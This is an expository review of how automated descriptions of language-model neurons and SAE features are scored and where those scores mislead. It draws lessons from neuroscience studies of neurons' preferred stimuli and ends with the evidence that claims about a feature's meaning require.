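It averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions therefore carried information, but much less than a simulation score of 0.8 suggests.

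Among these neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score didn't indicate a more accurate description. But all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range, so this doesn't show that simulation scores are useless in general. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, so a description that fitted only the strong activations would have low recall.

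They then asked whether the neurons had the causal role their descriptions suggested. For example, to test a neuron described as "years", they start with a prompt the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is", and replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year, such as 1999. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2000.

Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. One likely reason is that the model spreads each concept over many neurons, so changing one neuron has little effect. Another result supports this explanation. Simple classifiers trained to recognize a concept from the activations of 16 neurons reached an F1 of 0.73 when the neurons' descriptions were close to the concept, and 0.69 when the neurons were chosen at random from the same layer. A neuron can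 therefore help predict a concept without having any special role in representing it.

Newer descriptions of SAE features have similar problems. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new texts from a description and measured how reliably the texts activated the feature. They tested two layers in each of three models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Neuronpedia's default descriptions, written by GPT-4o-mini, had average success rates between 16 and 38 percent. Descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did better, but their averages never exceeded 56 percent.

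In one example, GPT-5 described a feature as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence with several such verbs didn't activate the feature at all, but a sentence listing film titles that contained the word "Hates" activated it about four times as strongly as the strongest example on Neuronpedia. "Hates" is such a verb, so the description may well have fitted the top examples while being far too broad.

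He and colleagues trained their own explainer to produce descriptions that lead to strong activations. It did better, with averages between 27 and 58 percent. This test rewards precision but not recall, so a description limited to film titles containing "Hates" could do very well even if the feature also fired on the word elsewhere.

### Scores for models that never learned anything

A description can also predict a feature's activations accurately when the model hasn't learned the concept the description names. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

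They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three kinds of random model. The first had the weights from before training. For the second, the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. As a control, the team also ran the trained model on noise by giving each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

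The team sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described the features and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. An earlier study of single-layer models had also found that these scores distinguished trained models from random ones.

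A random network can have predictable features because it gives a word the same embedding each time and transforms it with the same weights. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a particular word, such as the "trainers" feature that Heap and colleagues found in a model that had never been trained. That feature fired whether the word meant sports shoes or people who teach tennis. A judge given the description "the word 'trainers'" could predict very well when the feature would fire. In the control, the word has no consistent embedding, so the SAE can't find a feature for it.

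The trained models did have different features, although the average scores didn't reveal this. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate a feature with the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. H is zero if the feature fires on a single token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more of them. In the trained models, average entropy increased in later layers. In the random models it was usually lower and didn't increase in this way. Features in random models also tended to be harder to predict if they fired on many different tokens. The trained model had some features that fired on many tokens and were still easy to predict, as one would expect of a feature for an abstract concept.

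The descriptions may still be accurate, since "the word 'trainers'" may correctly describe when the feature fires. Nor does the result show that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models, an interpretation Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. But a high average score can't show that an SAE has discovered something the model learned. The same problem arises with the untrained image network whose units responded to colour and the random directions in BERT that had clear top examples. Chen describes a related 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs with random feature directions scored close to trained ones.

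An average can also hide which features are easy to interpret. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation of all features. In the SAEs they studied, which had 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often typically supplied about 8 percent of the total activation. The most dominant features were systematically less interpretable, so an average that counts every feature equally overstates how much of the model's activity the descriptions explain.

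### Scores without reading the description

The way researchers construct test items can give away the answers. Chen examined this in 1,001 fuzzing test runs stored on Neuronpedia, which covered 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. A typical run had 20 activating passages and 5 others.

In an activating passage, Neuronpedia's software marks only the tokens whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest activation. In each non-activating passage, it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens in an activating passage, rounded up, and this average includes weakly active tokens. For example, if every activating passage has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1, each activating passage gets one mark and each non-activating passage gets three. On average, activating passages had 1.9 marks and non-activating passages had 3.6.

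Chen tested a rule that used this difference without the description or the text. Chen gave it the number of marks in the non-activating passages, and it answered "yes" whenever a passage had a different number. For feature 24047, every non-activating passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so the rule was right on all 25. Over all the runs, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges.

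Chen gave the rule the number to look for, an advantage the judges lacked. A second version worked out the number from the marks alone, by assuming that the passages with the most marks were the non-activating ones. It scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language-model judges. On features from Gemma 2, the original rule scored 0.981 and the judges 0.794. The second version's lead on those features was too uncertain to confirm, because Chen had only 27 runs covering 12 features.

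Simulation tests can contain clues too. Neuronpedia's stored snippets for GPT-2 Small usually have 17 tokens, and 91 percent of the activating ones peak at the ninth, or middle, token. A rule that predicts activity only on the middle token had an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. On OpenAI's test sets for GPT-2 XL, a rule that used only each passage's average activation scored 0.29, well above GPT-4's 0.16. A judge can therefore get a fairly good simulation score by recognizing which passages contain strong activations, even if it can't tell which words cause them.

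These findings don't show that the language models used the clues, so Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items to give activating and non-activating passages the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's score dropped to 0.499, chance level, but the score of one of the original judges, Llama 3.1 70B, hardly changed. The other judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept activating passages in which the middle token was unmarked. Gemini may have relied on that clue, or those passages may have been harder to judge.

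A more direct check is to give the judge the wrong description. Chen cut 64-token passages so that the peak activation could fall anywhere in them, then asked a commercial model called Jev to simulate 49 features of GPT-2 Small. With the correct descriptions, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features, this fell to 0.013. A smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the correct descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Evidently, the descriptions contained real information about the features, and both models used it.

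Chen sets several limits on the main finding. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with one version of the software, and the website may have used another. Nearly all the stored runs come from one SAE. The results concern how high the scores are, not whether researchers have ranked features or SAEs in the wrong order. Chen tested whether the clues changed the order of features and found no clear evidence that they did. But the test also failed to detect a clue that Chen had planted, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

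### Whether machine judges can replace people

Several teams have tested whether a language model agrees with people closely enough to replace a human annotator. They usually leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that annotator did, with a small allowance in the model's favour.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), three graduate students read descriptions of 100 features and chose which of three sets of text matched each one. The language model passed against all three students. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), three graduate students did two 50-item tasks. They compared pairs of neuron descriptions in one and judged how complete descriptions were in the other. One model passed against all three students on the comparisons, and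 another passed against two on completeness.

These results support using models for the same kinds of judgement, but none of the tasks asked people to predict a feature's activations. People and a model can also agree on which text fits a description even when the description is wrong about the feature.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a similar check for the effects of amplifying a feature. On 25 features, the model found 98 percent of the effects that a human annotator found, and the annotator also saw 90 percent of the effects the model reported. The annotator hadn't seen the model's verdict on each sample but had read its general note about the feature's effects. The annotator therefore knew what to look for, which may have increased the agreement.

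A successful prediction by a machine judge shows that a description contains enough information for that model, but a person may not be able to use it as well. When Chiaburu and colleagues tested descriptions of image features for branches and water, a language model predicted the activations considerably better than people did. A person may also lack background knowledge that the model has. For example, one feature that He and colleagues studied responds to code in the Dart programming language, which many people wouldn't recognize from a description.

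Errors in the other direction are possible too. People can look at the original examples and notice something that the explainer left out, but a judge that receives only the description can't. If the explainer and the judge are similar models, they may also both interpret a vague phrase in a way that a human reader wouldn't.

For images, Zimmermann and colleagues could check their automated score against tens of thousands of human responses. The closest equivalent for predictions about text is a check by Jin and colleagues, which used three annotators and 30 features. The annotators and GPT-5-mini made nearly the same predictions even though they worked from different descriptions. That agreement is encouraging for features that fire on a few obvious words, but less so for features with subtle grammatical patterns, which the crowd workers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* tended to miss.

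People and models can disagree much more on harder judgements. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and three psychologists independently judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists discussed their disagreements and accepted 138. The model accepted 286, including 103 of those 138, so the psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the features it accepted. The model and the psychologists agreed on about 70 percent of all candidates, but rejecting every candidate would have matched the psychologists 81 percent of the time. In the final procedure, a psychologist reviews the model's labels and sends uncertain cases to a panel of three.

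## What neuroscience learned from preferred stimuli

Neuroscientists were describing neurons by the stimuli that drive them most strongly decades before anyone did the same with units in artificial networks, so they have had longer to find out where such descriptions fail. Much of their evidence comes from recording single neurons in the visual cortex while an animal is shown pictures.

### Receptive fields and tuning curves

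A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Its firing rate, the number of spikes per second, is the closest equivalent of a unit's activation. Many neurons fire at a baseline rate even when the animal sees only a blank screen, so a stimulus can lower their firing rate as well as raise it.

A visual neuron's receptive field is the part of the scene where a stimulus can change its firing rate. A tuning curve shows how the rate changes as one property of the stimulus varies, such as the orientation of a bar of light, and the preferred stimulus is the one at the peak. A common formula for such a curve is

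r(θ) = b + A · exp( −(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ² )

where θ is the bar's orientation, θ₀ is the preferred orientation, b is the baseline rate, A is the height of the peak above the baseline and σ is the width of the curve.

Suppose two neurons both respond most to a vertical bar, with a baseline of 5 spikes per second and a peak of 45. One has a tuning width (σ) of 10 degrees and the other 40. If the experimenter tilts the bar by 30 degrees, the first neuron's rate falls to about 5 and the second's only to about 35. Someone who knew only the neurons' preferred stimulus could not predict this difference.

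### From bars of light to critical features

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. Spots of light had little effect on most cells, but one cell fired vigorously when the edge of a glass slide cast a moving line on the screen. They then tested bars and edges and found that many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) responded best to one orientation. Simple cells also needed the light and dark parts of the pattern to be in particular places, while complex cells still responded when the pattern shifted slightly.

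Bars are convenient because they have few properties, and an experimenter can vary them one at a time. But the method assumes that the best stimulus is some kind of bar or edge. An experimenter who tests only bars will find a best one even for a cell that responds much more strongly to something else.

Charles Gross and his colleagues recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing. In the 1960s, they found a cell that responded to none of their prepared stimuli but did respond when someone waved a hand in front of the screen. They then tested cut-out shapes for hours and found that the cell responded more strongly the more a shape resembled a monkey's hand. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (Bardon, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Gross's group also found cells that responded more to faces than to hands or to faces without eyes. Calling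 these "hand cells" and "face cells" assumes that the everyday words name the properties the cells respond to.

Keiji Tanaka's reduction procedure, from the 1980s and 1990s, relied less on such words:

1. Show the animal many objects and keep the one that drives the cell most strongly.
2. Simplify the picture, for example by removing its colour, its texture or one of its parts.
3. Keep the simplification if the response stays as strong, and otherwise try a different one.
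4. Stop when every further simplification weakens the response.

Tanaka called what remained the cell's critical feature. For example, a cell that responds to an apple might respond just as strongly to a red disc with a short line on top, but only weakly to the disc or the line alone. Each step is a causal experiment, like the edits that narrowed down the label of the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The result still depends on the starting object and the simplifications the experimenter thinks of. The procedure also produces only one critical feature, even if the cell would respond equally well to an unrelated one.

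Khosla and Wehbe (2026) describe a circular problem in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization*. To learn what a part of the brain represents, researchers need to present its best stimulus, but they don't know what that is until they have presented it. According to Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, researchers traditionally relied on intuition, earlier findings and luck to find it.

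### Closed-loop synthesis

In 2019, three teams published ways to search for strong stimuli without choosing a family of pictures in advance. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, worked with mice:

1. Record. They showed each mouse 5,000 different natural images, for half a second each, and recorded more than 2,000 neurons in V1. They showed another 100 images ten times each to measure how reliable the responses were.
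2. Fit a model. Overnight, they trained an artificial network to predict every neuron's response from the image, the mouse's eye position, its pupil size and whether it was running.
3. Optimize an image. For 150 neurons in each mouse, they started from a random image and used activation maximization to raise the model's predicted response.
4. Show it to the animal. Over the following days, they presented these images to the same mouse and measured the real responses of the same neurons.

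Most exciting inputs, or MEIs, are images optimized using a model of how neurons respond. They need to be tested on real neurons because the model could be wrong about images unlike the ones it learned from. Across all five mice, the model's predictions for the MEIs had an average correlation of 0.68 with the recorded responses.

The team compared each neuron's MEI with the best pattern according to a simpler, linear model of the neuron, and with the best Gabor pattern. A Gabor pattern is a patch of blurred stripes that textbooks give as the preferred stimulus of a V1 simple cell. The team also searched 5,000 new photographs for each neuron's best natural image, and showed it both whole and cropped to the size and position of the MEI.

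| MEI compared with | Neurons tested | Stronger response to MEI | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear pattern | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best cropped photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Best whole photograph | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The MEIs usually drove neurons more strongly than the comparison images did, but many of the differences for single neurons were too small to distinguish from noise. The margin over typical photographs was much larger. The model predicted that only 1.6 percent of the cropped photographs would drive a neuron more than half as strongly as its MEI, and only 0.04 percent would drive it more than three quarters as strongly.

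Walker and colleagues also used the images as templates, predicting a neuron's response to any picture from how closely the picture matched the template. The MEIs made worse templates than the linear patterns, even though they drove the neurons more strongly. This makes sense, since a linear pattern is fitted to responses across the full range of images, while an MEI reflects only the strongest response.

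In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Bashivan and colleagues used a similar loop in monkeys. They recorded from V4, an area between V1 and the inferotemporal cortex, and modelled it with a network trained to recognize objects. Their synthesized images typically drove the targeted sites about 40 percent more strongly than the best natural images they had tested. They also tried to drive one site while keeping others quiet, and achieved considerable but imperfect control, even over sites with overlapping receptive fields.

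Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used a neuron's recorded responses to guide the search for preferred images, without a model of the neuron. An image generator produced a set of pictures, the monkey viewed them, and a genetic algorithm combined and altered the ones that produced the most spikes to make the next set. The resulting images drove inferotemporal neurons more strongly than large numbers of natural images did. Similarity to a neuron's evolved images also predicted its responses to new pictures, so the evolved images were informative about responses below the neuron's maximum too.

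### Responses outside the tested set

In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that decades of research with bars and gratings had left much of V1 unexplained. Researchers had chosen stimuli based on their theories and tended to record the cells that responded well to them. A neuron's preferred stimulus might therefore be one that nobody had tried.

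The mouse experiments support this concern. Many of Walker and colleagues' MEIs contained corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular dots, even though the theory that neurons respond to oriented edges is most firmly established for V1. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) synthesized MEIs for macaque V1 and consistently found oriented edges and gratings. This result fits the theory and shows that an open search can also confirm an old description.

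Even when researchers correctly identify a neuron's preferred stimulus, the neuron may prefer many others too. In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One cell responded to several different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost none of the other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. The press soon linked these cells to the old idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to a single person or thing. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of that idea, notes that Quian Quiroga did not believe he had found one.

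Each patient had seen only about a hundred pictures. In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues, including Quian Quiroga, estimated from these recordings that a typical cell in the region responds to about 0.54 percent of the things a person can recognize. If a person recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, a typical cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

A short calculation shows why such a cell can look as if it responds to only one thing. If it has a 0.54 percent chance of responding to each of 100 unrelated pictures, the chance that it responds to exactly one is

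100 × 0.0054 × 0.9946⁹⁹ ≈ 0.32

and the chance that it responds to at least one is about 0.42. About three quarters of the cells that respond to anything would therefore respond to a single picture, despite having dozens of other effective stimuli.

Some recordings revealed a second effective stimulus. *A theory of the brain* describes one cell that fired to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not to other landmarks, and another that fired to a spider and a snake but not to other animals. The stimuli in each pair are related, so a cell's other effective stimuli may not be a random collection. But a researcher who had shown only the Eiffel Tower would have given the first cell too narrow a label.

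### What face cells respond to

Face cells are a hard case for labeling because faces really are the natural images that drive them most strongly. Bardon and colleagues tested whether the cells respond to faces as a category or to visual properties that faces usually have. They defined a face cell by the index

FSI = (r_f − r_n) / (r_f + r_n)

where r_f and r_n are its average responses to faces and to other objects, after subtracting the baseline. They required an index above 0.5. For a cell that both kinds of picture excite, this means that its response to faces is more than three times as strong.

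They then used the method of Ponce and colleagues to evolve 39 images for such cells. As a group, these images drove the cells about as strongly as faces did. Pictures of human faces raised one cell's firing rate by 26 spikes per second on average, other objects lowered it by 4, and the evolved images raised it by 64.

People rarely saw faces in the evolved images. When participants described each one in a single word, they wrote "monkey" 14 percent of the time and "face" only 4 percent. The generator could draw recognizable faces, since participants most often wrote "face" for photographs of faces that the team had redrawn in its style. The evolved images still looked slightly more like faces than images evolved for other cells. Natural images that people rated as more face-like also tended to produce stronger responses, even among images without faces. The label "face" therefore predicts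 responses to natural images fairly well but fails on images that have the usual features of a face without showing one.

Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) came to a similar conclusion in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*. Researchers had studied face cells almost entirely with faces, but Vinken and colleagues showed monkeys hundreds of ordinary objects. They found that the cells' responses to these objects were graded and predicted how strongly each cell favoured faces. The responses also gave information about the cells' tuning that responses to faces alone did not. Colour and simple shape didn't account for the pattern.

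Khosla and Wehbe found further support in people. They trained artificial networks from scratch to predict activity in several regions of the human visual cortex, including one that responds strongly to faces. The networks developed face detectors without being given category labels. When the researchers removed all images of the preferred category from the training data, most of the selectivity remained. Patterns in the other images were evidently enough for a network to learn most of the region's selectivity for faces.

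*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. The researchers showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and described each picture by 60 numbers from an artificial network. For each cell, they found the direction in this 60-dimensional space along which its response increased, once using only the faces and once using only the other objects. If a face cell responded to the same general properties in every picture, the two directions should match.

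The directions for faces and objects matched between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Then only the direction for faces changed. In one group of face cells, 62 percent clearly reversed their tuning to faces along the two main dimensions of the space. The later responses also contained more information about whose face it was. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells first help detect a face, using properties that other objects can share, and then help distinguish one face from another.

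Earlier studies that averaged the response over time would have combined these stages. The computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that researchers should stop defining tuning strictly as a cell's fixed response to certain stimuli. If she is right, even a complete tuning curve can leave out part of how a cell responds.

### The low end of the range

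Karantzas and colleagues studied the stimuli that neurons respond to least. They analysed recordings of 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, with two macaques for each area. In each session, a monkey saw between 7,500 and 15,000 different images. They then trained a "digital twin", an artificial network that predicts each neuron's response to any image, and used it to estimate responses to 1.2 million photographs.

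They kept the neurons for which the twin's predictions had a correlation of more than 0.4 with the average recorded responses to new images. This left 443 neurons in V1 but only 205 in V4, about half of those recorded. They then calculated the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses:

skewness = average of ((r − μ) / s)³

where r is the response to one image, μ is the neuron's average response and s is the standard deviation. A neuron that responds strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest has a high skewness. The team called neurons with a skewness above 2 "sparse" and those below it "non-sparse". There was no natural gap at 2, so the division is a matter of convenience.

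The results for least exciting stimuli cover only the non-sparse neurons, 315 in V1 and 168 in V4. These neurons tended to have higher baseline firing rates, so there was more activity for a stimulus to suppress. A sparse neuron is nearly silent for most images, so it has no clear least exciting stimulus.

For each non-sparse neuron, the team synthesized a most exciting input and a least exciting input, and found the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses. All the images for a neuron had the same overall contrast within its receptive field, so faintness alone couldn't explain a low response. The team acknowledges that this control doesn't remove every effect of contrast.

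The images that excited a neuron least tended to share features, as did those that excited it most. In V4, a neuron might respond strongly to one arrangement of curves, colours or textures and fall below its baseline for another. The team ranked about 200,000 computer-generated scenes by each neuron's predicted response and compared the ten lowest using DreamSim, the similarity measure used in the automated scores for image units. These scenes resembled one another more than they resembled random scenes for all 168 neurons in V4 and 281 of the 315 in V1. The same was true of the ten highest scenes for all the V4 neurons and 293 of those in V1.

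The least activating image also helped predict the responses of non-sparse V4 neurons. The team scored each computer-generated scene by its similarity to the neuron's most activating image and to its least activating one. For non-sparse neurons, a linear formula using both scores explained an average of 23 percent of the variation in predicted responses, compared with 4 percent when random images replaced the two extremes. Replacing either one alone also made the predictions significantly worse. For sparse neurons, the formula explained 13 percent, and replacing the least activating image made little difference.

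So the low end contains information that the high end lacks, at least for neurons with room to fall below their baseline. The team saw no consistent relationship between a neuron's two extremes, such as opposite orientations, that would let someone predict the low end from the high end. An independent study of V4 had also found no consistent relationship. But the two extremes together explained only 23 percent of the variation, at least with this measure of similarity and a linear formula.

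Most of these results describe the digital twins, because the team didn't show the synthesized images to the monkeys. But the team did check the twins against recorded responses to 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4. The image with the lowest predicted response typically produced a recorded response below the baseline in non-sparse neurons, while sparse neurons' recorded responses to such images were spread over the whole range. The same images were also extreme for separately trained models.

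The same pattern appeared in three visual areas in mice. In both mice and macaques, an image that strongly excited one neuron often suppressed others, and in the macaques this held even for neurons in a different animal. Neurons in an area may therefore share a set of features that raise the firing of some and lower the firing of others.

### Different images with the same effect

A single best image also can't show which changes a neuron tolerates. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) therefore synthesized 20 images for each neuron, making them as different from one another as possible. Each image had to produce at least 85 percent of the predicted response to the neuron's MEI.

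Some neurons responded only when the pattern was almost unchanged, like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, and others still responded when the whole pattern shifted, like their complex cells. In many others, one part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture, a behavior nobody had described before. A single MEI would show only one piece of that texture, so a viewer would have no reason to think that other pieces would also excite the neuron.

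The team showed the images to mice and measured the responses of 500 neurons, chosen from those with the most varied image sets. On average, the varied images produced 75 percent of the response to the MEI, somewhat below the model's prediction. Images that differed from the MEI by the same amount in random directions produced much weaker responses, so the neurons tolerated only specific kinds of change.

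Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, ran two image searches at once on the same recording site in a monkey. One search used a generator of abstract textures, and the other used a generator of realistic objects. For one site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the first search produced a brown curved surface and the second produced a bird-like animal on grass. Both images drove the site equally well, and they shared a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the second image.

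Wang and Ponce suggest that such sites respond to local details that can occur in very different scenes, which would explain why a neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Their measurements weakly support this idea. They mapped which parts of each image were most associated with the response, and the two maps for a site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites. Some sites also recorded several neurons at once, so an apparent response to two things could come from two neurons. Wang and Ponce don't rule out that some neurons are polysemantic.

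For a neuron with linear tuning, simple algebra shows why very different stimuli can have the same effect. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* describes the response of a face cell to an unfamiliar face as

r = c · f + c₀

where f is a list of numbers for the face's shape and appearance, c is the cell's preferred direction and c₀ is a constant. If a change v to the face satisfies c · v = 0, then

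c · (f + v) + c₀ = c · f + c₀

and the response stays the same. Suppose f contains only the width of the face and the darkness of the hair, and c is (2, 1). Widening the face by 1 and lightening the hair by 2 changes the response by 2 − 2, or zero. With 50 numbers instead of two, there are 49 independent ways to change a face without affecting the cell. The formula also has no peak, so the "preferred" face is just the most extreme one available in the cell's direction.

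### Controlled stimuli and populations

Simple stimuli are still useful alongside open searches. Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon defended them in *In Praise of Artifice* (2005), when many neuroscientists were turning to natural images. A natural image has so many properties that it is hard to tell which one caused a strong response. An experimenter can vary one property of a bar, grating or other artificial pattern to test a specific explanation. Rust and Movshon thought natural images were more useful for checking whether a model built this way also works under ordinary conditions.

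This doesn't conflict much with Olshausen and Field's complaint, because a search can suggest an explanation that researchers can then test with controlled stimuli. Karantzas and colleagues found images that excite and suppress each neuron, but they haven't yet tested whether colour, shape, texture or some combination is responsible.

Other neuroscientists object to describing neurons one at a time. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* points out that finding the best sound for a neuron reveals little about how the whole population represents that sound. In those recordings, most sounds drove most neurons only weakly. Most of the stimuli a typical neuron responds to are far from its best one, and most of the neurons affected by a typical stimulus respond more strongly to something else.

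A population can also contain information that no single cell provides. A face cell that follows the linear formula can't distinguish a wide face with light hair from a narrower one with dark hair, but a second cell with a different preferred direction can. Ding and colleagues found something similar in mouse V1. Two varied images for a neuron both excited it strongly, but a simple classifier could usually use the surrounding population's activity to identify which one the mouse had seen. Its median accuracy was 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

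### Which lessons apply to artificial networks

Many of these problems also occur in artificial networks. A dataset can omit a unit's best stimulus, just as a set of bars can omit a neuron's, and a small sample can make a polysemantic unit look as specific as the Jennifer Aniston cell. The algebra showing that different faces can activate a cell equally applies directly to any feature that is a direction in a network's activation space. Low-activating images have also improved people's and machines' predictions for image units, as they did for non-sparse neurons. SAE features are more like sparse neurons, because their activations are never negative and are zero for most inputs.

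Noise is a problem mainly for neuroscientists. A neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same picture is shown, so they have to average over repeated showings, and even a perfect description of the neuron would leave some variation unexplained. Walker and colleagues' model reached 78 percent of the accuracy that the noise allowed. A trained network normally gives the same activation for the same input, so noise in the network doesn't explain why a description fails to predict that activation.

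Recording time also limits neuroscientists, but it is mostly not a constraint for people studying networks. Karantzas and colleagues could collect at most about 20,000 responses from each neuron, so they needed a model to study 1.2 million photographs. Limited recording time gave neuroscientists a practical reason to concentrate on stimuli that produce strong responses. Someone studying a network can record a feature's activation on every input in a large dataset, so a catalogue that shows only the top 20 omits measurements that were easy to collect.

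Researchers can also read a network's weights, calculate exactly how each pixel affects a unit, and change one activation while leaving everything else alone. A neuroscientist who wants a gradient has to get it from a model of the neuron, and errors in the model can end up in the synthetic image. Closed-loop experiments therefore show the image to the animal to check how the neuron responds. With a network, researchers optimize the image on the network itself, so they know what activation it produces.

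This removes only one source of error, however. Bardon and colleagues also confirmed that their images activated the real neurons, but people looking at the images mostly didn't see the faces that the neurons' label would suggest. People can misinterpret a stimulus even when it has been shown to drive the feature.

Specific findings about neurons may not apply to artificial networks. Wang and Ponce ran their two searches on units in artificial image networks as well as in monkeys. In the networks, the texture generator produced higher activations than the object generator in every layer they tested, including the last one, whose units represent kinds of object. In the monkeys, the texture generator also did better in V1 and V4, but the two generators did about equally well in the posterior inferotemporal cortex. Karantzas and colleagues mention that some image networks have directions whose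 two ends represent opposite meanings, while the stimuli at the two ends of a neuron's range seemed unrelated.

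## What a claim about a feature should have to show

A researcher who labels a feature "contracts" may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the feature's strongest activations occur on contracts, that it activates on contracts and little else, that texts activate it because they are contracts, or that the model uses it when dealing with contracts.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that an experiment can test a claim only if the claim rules something out. They complain that papers on single units often show only that the input that activates a unit most has some recognizable quality. An experiment could show such a claim to be false, but the claim reveals little about how the network works.

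Hypotheses about neurons that respond selectively, for example to curves, differ in how well they can be tested. Nobody can test whether such neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, because it's unclear what would count against the claim. People can test whether the network contains such neurons, but finding some means little unless they know how many to expect by chance. A better hypothesis predicts that removing the neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, and that removing more selective neurons will lower it more. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that removing directions that combine several neurons will lower accuracy further than removing single neurons.

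### The least evidence for each claim

To support a claim about a feature's strongest activations, a researcher needs to test the label on top examples that weren't used to write it. One way is to split the corpus in half, write the label from the top 20 snippets in one half, and check it against the top 20 in the other. If the first 20 all happened to be leases and the second 20 included loans, the label "rental agreements" would fail. Taking the second set from a different source is better still, because a BERT neuron's top sentences could suggest song lyrics in one dataset and historical dates in another.

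Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter version of this rule in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a task. They keep one test set private. For the task of completing sentences with the right name, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test sets.

The claim that a feature fires on contracts and little else requires two samples in addition to the maximally activating examples. One covers the feature's whole activation range and shows how often the text that activates it is a contract. The other consists of contracts chosen without regard to activation and shows how many of them don't activate the feature.

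*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar test. A language model rates how clearly a description's concept appears in natural texts, some from the top of the feature's activation range and some from lower percentiles. The purity score is high if the texts with the strongest activations contain the concept and few others do. The language model also writes new texts from the description, and the clarity score measures whether these activate the feature more than ordinary text does.

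A description can score high on purity but low on clarity. One feature responded to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Purity was high because the word "belt" appeared in the natural texts that activated the feature. Clarity was low because the description was too vague to produce new texts that activated it. Puri and colleagues also examined published descriptions of neurons in a Llama 3.1 model. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

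A claim about what causes a feature to activate should be tested by changing the input. If the feature responds to contracts, replacing "shall" with "must" throughout a contract should make little difference. If it responds to the word "shall", the same edit should turn it off, and adding "shall" to a recipe should turn it on. The researcher should write down both predictions before the test. A control edit, such as replacing another word that is equally common, is also useful because any change to a text might disturb the feature.

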